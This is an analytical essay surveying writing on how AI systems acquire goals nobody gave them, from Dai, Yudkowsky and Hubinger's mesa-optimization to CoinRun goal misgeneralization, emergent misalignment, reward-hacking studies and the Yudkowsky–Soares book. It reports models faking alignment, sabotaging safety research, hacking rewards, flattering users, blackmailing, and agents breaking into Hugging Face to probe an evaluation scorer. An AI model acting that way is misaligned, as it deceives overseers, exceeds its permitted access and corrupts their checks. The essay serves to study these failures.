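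Tegmark dismisses evil and conscious robots in his first chapter but takes self-arising goals seriously in his seventh. His account of how a machine's goals change differs from the films'. The machine may begin with exactly the goals its makers wanted, and it doesn't need to hate anyone.

Tegmark's explanation of why the machine might abandon its goals is incomplete. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he draws on evolution, comparing the machine to people who ignore their genes' goal by using birth control. But he says people do this because they are loyal to their feelings, such as hunger and lust. For the comparison to work, the machine would need an equivalent of feelings, and Tegmark doesn't say where it would get one. It could come from training, which can leave a network with rules of thumb that fail in new surroundings, like those of the insects in Tegmark's chapter that fly into candle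 flames.

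## What researchers wrote about goals that arise in training

Long before *Life 3.0*, researchers had discussed how selection or training could give a machine goals of its own, mostly on mailing lists and forums that few of Tegmark's readers would have seen.

### Mailing lists and forums, 2003 to 2018

On the last day of 2003, Wei Dai asked the SL4 mailing list why people aren't faithful servants of their genes. He thought people had kept having children because of built-in desires and beliefs learned in childhood, such as belief in a God who wants people to be fertile. Birth control let people get around the desires, and rival ideas were spreading too fast for the beliefs to last. Dai expected a superintelligent machine to get around its built-in desires just as easily, and thought it might also dismiss its makers' reasons for being friendly to humans as silly. In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary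 Argument for AI Misalignment*, he recalls that the message went mostly unnoticed and that he had largely forgotten it. When he later heard people at MIRI talk about inner and outer alignment, the idea seemed new to him. He thinks they probably reinvented it around 2016.

LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* dates Yudkowsky's version to about that year. In *Optimization daemons*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky argued that a system under enough optimization pressure can itself become an optimizer, which he called a daemon. In this sense humans are daemons of natural selection. He also imagined an advanced AI that optimizes one of its own parts so strongly that the part takes over and tries to maximize something that once correlated with having plenty of computer memory. This is close to his later account of the paperclip maximizer. To him, the pressure in existing systems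 seemed too weak to produce daemons.

The 2018 forum post *Open question* applied the worry to programs that make predictions. If people search for a program that has predicted well in the past and keep using it, they may find a "daemon", a program that has goals of its own and predicts well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive. Once conditions change, it could give false predictions that serve its goals. The writer didn't know whether this was a real problem, but suspected that the smallest circuit able to do a job would not have it. A daemon has to work out whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip that step and just predict. This was only limited reassurance, since almost all realistic training methods favour simple programs, which need not be the ones that do the least computing.

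Others doubted that daemons would be common. A commenter on *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* pointed out that low-level parts of the human brain, such as the visual system, never seem to try to take over. These texts offered arguments and analogies, and none showed the failure in a trained system. All except Dai's message came after Bostrom's book.

### Optimization that nobody planned

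Hubinger and colleagues turned the scattered discussion into a theory in 2019. They dropped the word "daemon", which came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the problem sound too human. They used "mesa-optimizer" to mean the trained network itself, not a smaller agent that emerges inside it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the goal an observer would infer from watching a system act. Even the bottle cap in the paper's example has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The mesa-objective is inside the system, so nobody can establish it just by watching. Most of the later experiments measured behaviour, so they found behavioural objectives.

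The theory explains how Bostrom's treacherous turn could begin. In what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, a system picks up some other goal in training, learns what its trainers reward, and does that to further its own goal.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimizers were very poorly understood. They thought it might be possible to prevent such systems from arising, in which case nobody would need to solve inner alignment. Their example of a maze with red doors was a thought experiment.

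### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran what they describe as the first experiments to show goal misgeneralization. The main one used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

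To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the system also contained a critic, a part that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to the estimates. Both parts had learned from the same correct rewards, and neither had learned to value the coin.

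*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* doesn't state in its text how often the agent missed the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It didn't seek out the coin and ran straight past it.

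Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. A rough calculation shows why so few levels can matter. Suppose an agent that only runs right always gets a coin at the end of a level and gets a randomly placed one 55% of the time. Its average score in the mixed training is

$$0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 5.5 = 9.91$$

When every coin is at the end of the level, an agent that goes for the coin and one that goes to the end both score 10, so the reward can't favour either. The researchers changed the levels but not the reward. In the changed levels, an agent that goes for the coin can still score 10. Its advantage is small, but training can act on it over many millions of steps.

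Langosco and colleagues also give a way to tell this failure from a badly chosen reward. A system trained on the wrong reward scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas a system that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on the reward used to train it. The smile machine would get the maximum score on its makers' objective, while the CoinRun agent often gets no reward.

They say plainly that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. A network could run right because it compares plans by how far right they lead, or because it has a habit of pressing the right-hand key unless something is in the way. To make "goal" more precise, they compared two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. They call it goal misgeneralization when the reward is low and

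$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

which means that the path is more likely to come from something that seeks a goal than from something that follows a fixed rule. On a small grid this worked well. An agent that headed reliably for the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, whereas one that had memorized a route and got lost elsewhere had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger settings, so nobody can simply run it on a language model.

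### Correct specifications in other systems

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind looked for the same failure in a wider range of systems. One of their examples had not been set up on purpose. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it didn't know in advance. In training it could follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that went in the wrong order, the agent followed the new bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. The agent that followed the wrong bot was skilled but had the wrong goal, and it did worse than an agent that acts at random, which usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

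Other cases from the two papers follow the same pattern:

| Intended task | Conditions in training | Change in the test | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chests with keys (Langosco and colleagues) | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect all the keys, including useless ones |
| Reach a yellow line (Langosco and colleagues) | The line was always yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went for the gem (89% of the time) |
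| Collect apples and avoid monsters (Shah and colleagues) | Short games, with monsters nearly always present | Long games, with the monsters often destroyed | Went on collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Work out sums, asking for unknown values (Shah and colleagues) | Ten worked examples, each with two unknowns | No unknowns | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering |

The system in the last row was a large language model that learned the task from examples in its instructions, without any reward. Its question was harmless, but the example shows that the failure isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

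The designers arguably did specify these tasks badly, because training levels are part of how they tell a system what they want. The CoinRun levels were ambiguous, and Langosco and colleagues write that greater variety may be necessary to "specify" the intended behaviour in new situations. If the word is used that broadly, almost any learned goal counts as a specification failure. The apples are harder to explain this way, because the agent did eat some apples during training and receive points for them, and it never received a point for a shield. As Shah and colleagues point out, training did contain the information that apples mattered and shields didn't. An agent that overvalued shields still did well enough for training to keep it.

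They say a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally or wants to pursue it. They also require that the system could quickly learn to do the intended task in the new situation, because a system that couldn't would merely lack the skill.

### From games to large models

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) tried to connect small failures, such as a game-playing agent running past a coin, to machines that threaten humanity. They observe that most earlier arguments about AI risk, including those in Bostrom's and Russell's books, used abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, without grounding them in modern machine learning. Their argument starts from a large model trained first on text and other data, then with rewards based on human feedback.

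Ngo and colleagues expect a system to be more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. This can lead to a bad goal even when nobody has worded anything badly. For example, many different tasks require resources, so a system could come to seek them for their own sake, like the cleaning robot that learned to seek a full battery. A system could also learn to pursue the feedback itself and try to maximize the number its supervisor records. Ngo and colleagues also count consistent mistakes in the reward as a source of bad goals. If supervisors often reward answers because they believe something false, a system may learn to be convincing instead of truthful.

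Such goals could apply well beyond the tasks used in training. One early language model, trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues take this helpful result as a sign that a model can learn a general goal from narrow examples. A harmful goal could generalize in the same way.

They also explain how training could produce the kind of machine Bostrom had warned about, which understands what people meant but doesn't adopt it as a goal. The training procedure, rather than the machine, selects the goals, and it favours low error and simple solutions. If a system plans with an accurate picture of the world but a slightly wrong picture of what is good, improving its picture of the world makes it pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

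Ngo and colleagues say they are analyzing conjectures that nobody had yet formalized or cleanly observed. They call it an open question how much networks plan towards goals when nobody designed them to plan.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The model learned to write such code. When asked about things unrelated to programming, it also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans.

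The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained other copies of the model on secure code, or on insecure code that a user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on security. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did not show it either. They repeated the training ten times for the insecure code and six times for each of the comparisons, so a single unlucky run can't explain the result. The educational version shows that insecure code was not enough by itself to cause the effect. The model learned different things depending on what the code implied about whoever would write it.

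In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It then became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have found nothing wrong. A follow-up paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model. Betley and colleagues say they have no comprehensive explanation. They mostly measured answers to questions, and a model can recommend enslaving humanity without working towards it.

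The researchers had chosen the insecure code on purpose. Later that year, Anthropic and Redwood Research studied something closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking In Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't want, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in invented documents, and then trained it on Anthropic's real coding tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected. In separate tests, it also pretended to be aligned in 50% of its responses and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases, although nobody had trained it to do either.

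Both kinds of failure occur here. The tasks rewarded cheating, which is a fault in the reward, and the model then acquired tendencies that the tasks didn't reward. Better tasks would have prevented both. When the researchers instead added instructions during training that broke the model's association between cheating on these tasks and being bad in general, the model cheated as often as before but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, admits that this sounds insane but expects it to work on more capable models too, though not completely on sufficiently advanced ones.

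Together with the educational code result, this is some of the best evidence that a reward doesn't determine which goals a system learns. The same reward for the same cheating produced different tendencies, depending on the context where the model learned to cheat. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.

### Research on given objectives continues

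Researchers still treat both given goals and self-arising goals as problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that training by reward could produce a misaligned agent in two general ways, through a badly specified goal or a wrongly generalized one, and that both can occur in the same system.

Some recent work still deals only with given goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a designer whose true preferences are $r^*$ and an agent that receives an imperfect version of them, $\hat r$. They prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any $\hat r$ that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about $r^*$ or limit the agent's abilities. They illustrate the danger of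 competence with a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there if its network is untrained but rearranges the world if it is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary reward.

The proof would be equally alarming if training had put $\hat r$ into the robot by accident, but the model doesn't quite cover that case. It assumes that $\hat r$ contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the designer's preferences. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because of where the coins happened to be, so its goal did contain such information. The model also assumes that the agent always pursues the objective it receives. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern development methods produce, including a reward learned from human choices, but a trained system may not pursue that reward.

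### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that they seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had intended the agents to break into another company, but it is hard to say which kind of failure this was.

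The agents may have had a badly specified goal. An evaluation score is only a stand-in for skill at cybersecurity. If the agents' objective was a high score, learning how the scorer worked was a sensible first step and an instrumental subgoal. The case would then resemble Bostrom's machine that seizes control of its reward signal, and people could try to fix it by choosing a better measure or protecting the scorer.

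The interest could also be a learned goal. An agent that trains on thousands of scored tasks may do better on nearly all of them if it works out how somebody will mark the result. Training would then reinforce investigating scorers, much as it reinforced collecting keys. Ngo and colleagues describe this fixation on feedback and note that it can happen without any mistake in the reward, because tampering with the feedback brings a high reward whatever the reward was meant to encourage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise suggests that reward tampering can count as goal misgeneralization.

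Langosco and colleagues' test, which looks at whether the system scores well or badly on its reward, doesn't help much here. An agent that gains control of a scorer will record a high score even if the scorer was supposed to measure exactly what people want, so a high score doesn't prove that the objective was wrong.

An experiment modeled on the one with the keys would be more useful. Researchers could give agents a task in which knowledge of the scorer can't affect the result, and make sure the agents know this. Agents that wanted only the score should then leave the scorer alone. If they kept investigating it, like the agent that gathered keys it couldn't use, they would probably have learned to value the investigation itself. METR's finding can't settle the question because it concerns the agents' apparent motive on one occasion. They apparently weren't mainly after the answers, which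 counts slightly against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which an agent takes the shortest route to a high score. But an agent may need to understand a scorer before it knows which answers would score well.

If the fault lay in one evaluation, repairing it may be enough. But if the agents learned to care about scorers in general, they will still care about them in every later evaluation, including those that developers use to check whether the repair worked.

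### Goals revised by reflection

Researchers have written much less about machines that think about their goals and change them, and most of what they have written is argument. In 2001, Yudkowsky discussed what he called a philosophical crisis, in which an AI discovers something that breaks its trust in its programmers, such as a deliberate lie or an unconscious prejudice. In his 2003 message, Dai worried that a machine would reject its makers' justifications after examining them. He thinks Yudkowsky's discussion probably influenced that message.

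*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, September 2014) set out the argument that later appeared in *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Tegmark adds that a machine trying to understand the world will probably also try to understand itself. He says it will then see its given goal from the outside and may look for loopholes in its programming to escape that goal.

Tegmark also objects to Bostrom's concept of a final goal, at least for a machine that will shape the entire future. A completely well-defined goal would have to state how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and there may be no such end in physics. Goals in purely physical terms, such as maximizing entropy or computing capacity, would keep their meaning however much a machine learned, but he knows of none that would also be good for people. A goal such as making human life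 more meaningful would be good for people, but a machine might eventually conclude that it isn't defined. He doesn't show what the machine would do then.

A language model assistant working on a long project has to check whether each step serves the user's request. It could also reason about what the request is for and why it follows requests at all. That reasoning might extend to situations far from anything in its training, where a goal it had learned slightly wrong would have unexpected results. The reasoning would then reveal an existing fault in the goal more than it would create a new goal.

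Thinking about a goal may also leave it unchanged. People can think about why they get thirsty without becoming less thirsty, and developers train models heavily to follow instructions. But hunger strikers have died for goals they adopted after reflection, even though they still needed food.

As of September 2025, there appeared to be no published experiment that directly studied what happens when a model questions its top-level goal. The closest was *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), in which Lucassen and colleagues tested whether language models of the GPT-4 generation move sensibly from a subgoal back up to the goal it serves. In anecdotes from long conversations, GPT-4o fairly often claimed to be conscious and to have the goal of surviving. Nobody controlled the conditions of those conversations, and the claims could come from familiar stories, as could the paperclip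 goal that Anthropic's model named.

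## Popular accounts that start from learned goals

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months reporters were asking Stuart Russell about it. After years of warning about the objectives people put into machines, he had to explain systems whose objectives, if they had any, nobody had specified.

### Russell on language models

In May 2023, Russell told CNN that nobody knows whether language models reason or whether they have "their own internal goals that they've learned". He expected any such goals to resemble human ones, because the models learn to imitate writing by people who had purposes.

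Later in the interview, Russell said that all AI technology so far depends on putting in a fixed objective and letting the machinery work out how to achieve it. That objective is the one engineers use in training, predicting the next word, while the internal goals he mentioned earlier belong to the trained model. Russell didn't explain this distinction to CNN's readers, and without it the two remarks seem to conflict.

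*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which he submitted to a United States Senate subcommittee that July, explains how a language model could acquire goals. People choose their words to serve larger goals, such as winning an argument, selling something or persuading someone to marry them, and the model learns to imitate those choices. Russell calls each goal a "mode" of writing. He expects a model to learn these modes much as it learns separate modes for French and English, even though its training text mixes the two languages. Once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model tends to choose words that serve that goal.

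Russell gives no formula, but his idea has a simple mathematical form. Let $g$ stand for a goal the writer might have. After some text $t$, a model that has learned these modes gives the next word $w$ the probability

$$P(w \mid t) = \sum_g P(g \mid t)\, P(w \mid t, g)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out treating a conversation as 1% likely to be a declaration of love. The user asks about its secret feelings, which is 50 times as likely in a declaration of love as in other conversations. The probability rises to

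$$\frac{0.01 \times 50}{0.01 \times 50 + 0.99} \approx 0.34$$

The model may now write something affectionate. If that sentence is ten times as likely in a declaration of love, the probability rises again, to about 0.83. The model's own words become part of the text it continues, so a mode can strengthen itself.

Russell's example is a conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine. Sydney declared its love for Roose and told him he didn't love his wife. He tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to the romance for pages. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts, a sensible precaution if modes build up as a conversation gets longer.

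The transcript shows that a model can write persistently as if it had a goal, but not whether the model had an internal goal involving Roose. Russell says only that the conversation "appears" to have activated a goal. Elsewhere in the testimony, he doubts that ChatGPT consults a coherent picture of the world and says that language models have difficulty making complex plans. He was writing before the reasoning models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

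Goals that a model absorbs in this way needn't be consistent, because millions of people wrote the training text for thousands of different purposes. Russell imagines a model persuading one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Such a model would switch between many goals, unlike the cleaning robot that learned to collect paper, which pursued the same wrong goal everywhere. Russell thinks it may be fine for a model to pursue human goals on people's behalf, for example by helping someone write a marriage proposal. He objects to a model pursuing them for itself, because almost any personal goal, such as finding a spouse or becoming rich, would be a problem in a machine.

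Russell still used the King Midas story in both this testimony and his December statement to the Senate forum. He writes that, within the standard model, the Midas problem is the most obvious way for AI to fail, and that a more intelligent machine might gather resources or deceive people "all in the service of a given objective". He says the literature on AI safety contains many scenarios of this kind, and a footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and his own *Human Compatible*. Russell therefore uses the best-known books as examples of the danger from objectives that people supply. He adds that the situation with language models is worse, because "we don't even know what their objectives are".

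Russell's general account of AI hardly changed to accommodate this. In July he wrote that people "of course" provide the objectives that machines pursue. By December he had replaced "of course" with "typically".

Russell's proposed remedy did change. In July, he saw no obvious way to fix the problems that come from imitating people, other than giving up on present language models as a route to general-purpose AI. He didn't suggest stating the objective more carefully. He still recommended research on assistance games and counted training with human feedback as a special case of them, but he compared the feedback methods companies use to a nuclear power plant that leaks continuously and explodes frequently.

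### Grown systems and what they want

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make learned goals the centre of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is the president of MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They develop the argument in chapters 2 to 5.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how engineers make a modern AI system. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. Engineers likewise know how to run the procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, but they can't look at the numbers and predict what the system will do. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares training to giving a plant soil, water and sunlight without knowing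 much about photosynthesis.

Chapter 3 uses "want" in a deliberately thin sense. Stockfish, a chess program, defends its pieces and lays traps, so Yudkowsky and Soares say it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want, because a system succeeds by behaving like something that wants to succeed. One of their examples is o1, an OpenAI model whose task was to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. One server wasn't running because of a mistake by the programmers, so o1 found an open port and started the server itself. This is good evidence of persistence, but people had given o1 the task, and starting the server was an instrumental subgoal.

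The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", supplies the step that the Midas story leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, as Hubinger and colleagues had done, but rely on the comparison much more. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels evolved a simple urge to hide nuts. In principle, they could instead have hidden nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and have offspring in spring, but that would take a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters before they could evolve one. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar, which used to lead them to nutritious food, and later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy.

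Training has the same bias, they argue, because it strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces useful behaviour now. They think chatbots have acquired something like a basic urge to flatter, which does serious harm when a user is close to psychosis. Even if training produced only careful planners, they add, the training data still wouldn't clearly distinguish being helpful from getting people to say you are helpful, just as the maze with red doors didn't distinguish doors from red things.

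Flattery is an imperfect example of a goal that nobody gave the model. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that training often rewarded it, so the reward is partly at fault. Flattery counts as a learned goal only to the extent that a model keeps flattering people in situations where its trainers would have marked flattery down.

Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly reject the older story. They write that the trouble won't be that AI's creators "make evil or foolish requests", and that training doesn't work "like a friendly genie granting your wish". In 2007, Yudkowsky had asked what a person would have to tell a genie to make a wish safe. Eighteen years later, he and Soares tell the public that developers have only a procedure that amplifies whatever scores well.

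Chapter 5, "Its Favorite Things", explains why a strange goal would be deadly. AI Frontiers summarizes the argument with the example of orangutans. Most people would like orangutans to flourish, but people cut down their forests for the land. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that a machine would keep people around because they are useful to it. They consider a machine that values truth and argue that, whatever exact measure of truth it uses, there will be more efficient ways to score well on it than feeding and housing the present human population. This part of the argument would apply equally well to a goal that somebody had typed in.

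### Evolution, breeding and upbringing

Most critics object to the comparison with evolution. Kraus points out that evolution had no supervising engineer who could pause it, test the results and change course. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong post, proposes replacing natural selection in the analogy with a breeder who chooses which animals reproduce.

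A breeder has far more control, and dogs are generally friendly to people. But breeders start with an animal whose main traits they already know, while training a network starts from random numbers. Breeders can also get what they select for in a way they didn't want, as the biologists did in Bostrom's flour beetle example. So comparing training to breeding makes it look more manageable but doesn't remove the problem.

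Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more technical objection. They founded the company Mechanize and say critics accuse their work of threatening the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, directly adjusts every parameter in the network. They think it is more like learning in a human brain, where upbringing predicts the result well. For example, a child raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably consider it immoral too.

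Yudkowsky and Soares had already discussed this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, written before the Mechanize essay, and concluded that it makes matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which can be one of four letters and so holds two bits. That comes to

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9 \times 2}{8} = 7.5 \times 10^8 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up more than a thousand times as much space. A genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying pays, so evolution sometimes took a shortcut and produced people who really care about honesty. A large network has room for an enormous number of separate patterns for appearing honest. Honest behaviour in training would then be weaker evidence of an honest character.

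The reply shows that a network could store such patterns, not that training will fill it with them. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions. But the objection has a gap too, because gradient descent can adjust parameters only according to how the system scores in training. If two goals lead to the same score, as running right and seeking the coin did in CoinRun, control over every parameter doesn't help to instil the intended one. The child taught that lending at interest is wrong might instead learn to condemn it in public and do it in private, and parents who see only the public behaviour couldn't tell the difference.

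Better training data can help a lot, as it did in the CoinRun experiment, but the researchers knew which two goals to separate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful system's goals to be too strange for anyone to guess in advance, and we can't tell from the CoinRun result whether they are right.

### Human goals or alien ones

Russell expects language models to pick up goals like ours, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals that are alien to us. Their supplement lists behaviour that they think supports this, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that every example is recognizably human, and note that Hitler was a real person.

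Their point is reasonable, and it supports Russell's account of how models acquire goals. Anthropic's researchers also traced some of their model's behaviour to characters it had learned to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* that being one person takes different machinery from predicting many people. Elsewhere in the supplement they add that you don't have to get drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. That is true, but it leaves open what, if anything, the predictor itself wants, and their examples don't suggest an answer.

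Barnett and colleagues also argue that if AIs turn out morally similar to people, superintelligent AIs should be about as acceptable as superintelligent people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay was not reassured, because people want different and often selfish things, so even a single human who became superintelligent might cause a disaster. Russell's objection to machines with personal goals is similar. Whether a goal is given or arises on its own matters more for how easily developers could recognize that it is bad than for whether it would be dangerous.

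Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is that no evidence could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. If a chatbot says it is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as weak evidence, because its makers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office.

Suppose a friendly system and an unfriendly one would each behave well in 99% of tests. Good behaviour then doesn't change the odds that a system is friendly. The odds that a coworker is harmless are already excellent, because everyone has met many coworkers and almost none were poisoners. Nobody has a similar record for superintelligent machines, so the comparison with a coworker's cookies makes the argument seem stronger than it is. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no such record either, and the lack of one gives them no reason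 to be nearly certain that the machine will be unfriendly.

The essay also says that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although millions of people use them daily. It appeared in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in seems to have been neither a plot against humanity nor something the agents' developers had asked for.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* questions an earlier step, from chapter 3. The reviewer says Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the assumption that a superintelligent machine would have long-term goals at all, even though many people imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that just answers questions. The reviewer grants that companies are trying to build agents that act on their own, which makes the assumption less important in practice. The reviewer remained uncertain after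 reading the book about whether developers can shape what an AI wants.

Writers also disagree about how many chances developers will get to make a machine's goals right. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test the goals only while the machine is too weak to take over, and that the goals must then hold up on the first try once it is strong enough. The paper-collecting robot had the same difficulty when it moved to a new home, except that its owners could have retrained it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which machines are hard to control but unable to defeat everyone. Kraus also finds no clear reason to expect an abrupt change from weak machines to strong ones. A slower transition would give developers more opportunities to notice a bad learned goal, provided the machine didn't hide it.

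### The older story inside the newer one

The Midas pattern appears even in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells the book's stories about Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In each story, something different happens when Mink becomes superintelligent.

| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| No complications | Mink cages people and forces them to chat and express delight all day and night |
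| One minor complication | Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs built for the purpose |
| One modest complication | Odd strings of text set off Mink's sense of engagement more strongly than real chat, so it has other AIs send it those |
| One big complication | Mink turns out to prefer angry chat partners to happy ones |

The version without complications could have come from Bostrom's chapter on perverse instantiation. Mink pursues exactly what the company trained it to pursue, and the company chose a bad objective. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a stupid toy example and don't expect reality to be so simple. With each added complication, the company's choice of objective explains less of the outcome. Nobody asked for anger, and a wiser objective might have led to an equally odd result.

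In all these versions, while Mink is still weak, it tells the company that it just wants to have good chats. The AIs in older books deceive people in the same way, but usually to serve a goal that somebody had stated badly. Mink may be hiding a goal that its makers have never thought of.

AI Frontiers follows a similar order when it explains the fourth chapter. Its first example is an AI that drugs people to make them express happiness, which is similar to Bostrom's electrodes example. It then mentions an AI with "some strange internal preference" as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. A reader who stopped after the first example would learn only the Midas story, and might think the solution was a better definition of happiness.

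Even a careful reviewer could treat the older and newer accounts as the same. Kraus places Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a long line of works that includes *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*. He says it stands out because they avoid the term "artificial general intelligence", spend little time on forecasts and, above all, want to suspend all efforts to make machines think. He describes their argument about strange learned goals a few paragraphs later, but doesn't include it among the differences.

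## What readers took from these works

A reader of Bostrom or Russell could easily conclude that a dangerous machine is one with a badly stated goal. The reader would have to infer more to conclude that researchers ignore goals nobody gave the machine. Many readers have written about badly stated goals, but few have accused researchers of ignoring self-arising ones. Those who come closest mostly say that researchers considered machines that choose their own goals and wrongly ruled them out.

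### Reviewers

In a hostile review of *Human Compatible* in *Nature*, the reviewer described Russell's examples as human purposes gone wrong in goal-directed machines, such as a household robot that cooks the cat, a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cancer cure quickly, and a robot that suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic. Each machine has a sensible task that leaves out something important. The reviewer therefore took Russell to be writing about given objectives, but objected that nothing so foolish deserves to be called intelligent. The reviewer also criticised Russell for reducing intelligence to skill at achieving objectives.

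The reviewer uses the examples to attack Russell's account of intelligence and doesn't ask where else a machine's goals could come from. The examples still come close to an objection about self-arising goals, because a robot with better judgment might refuse to roast the cat whatever its instructions, and would then be acting on a standard of its own.

Ernest Davis's review of *Superintelligence* also focused on how people could tell a machine to behave morally. The two bloggers who reviewed *Human Compatible* asked how an objective gets into a machine, but as a problem for Russell's proposal. A few reviews by people who chose to write about these books can show what an attentive reader might notice, but they are weak evidence of what other readers took from them.

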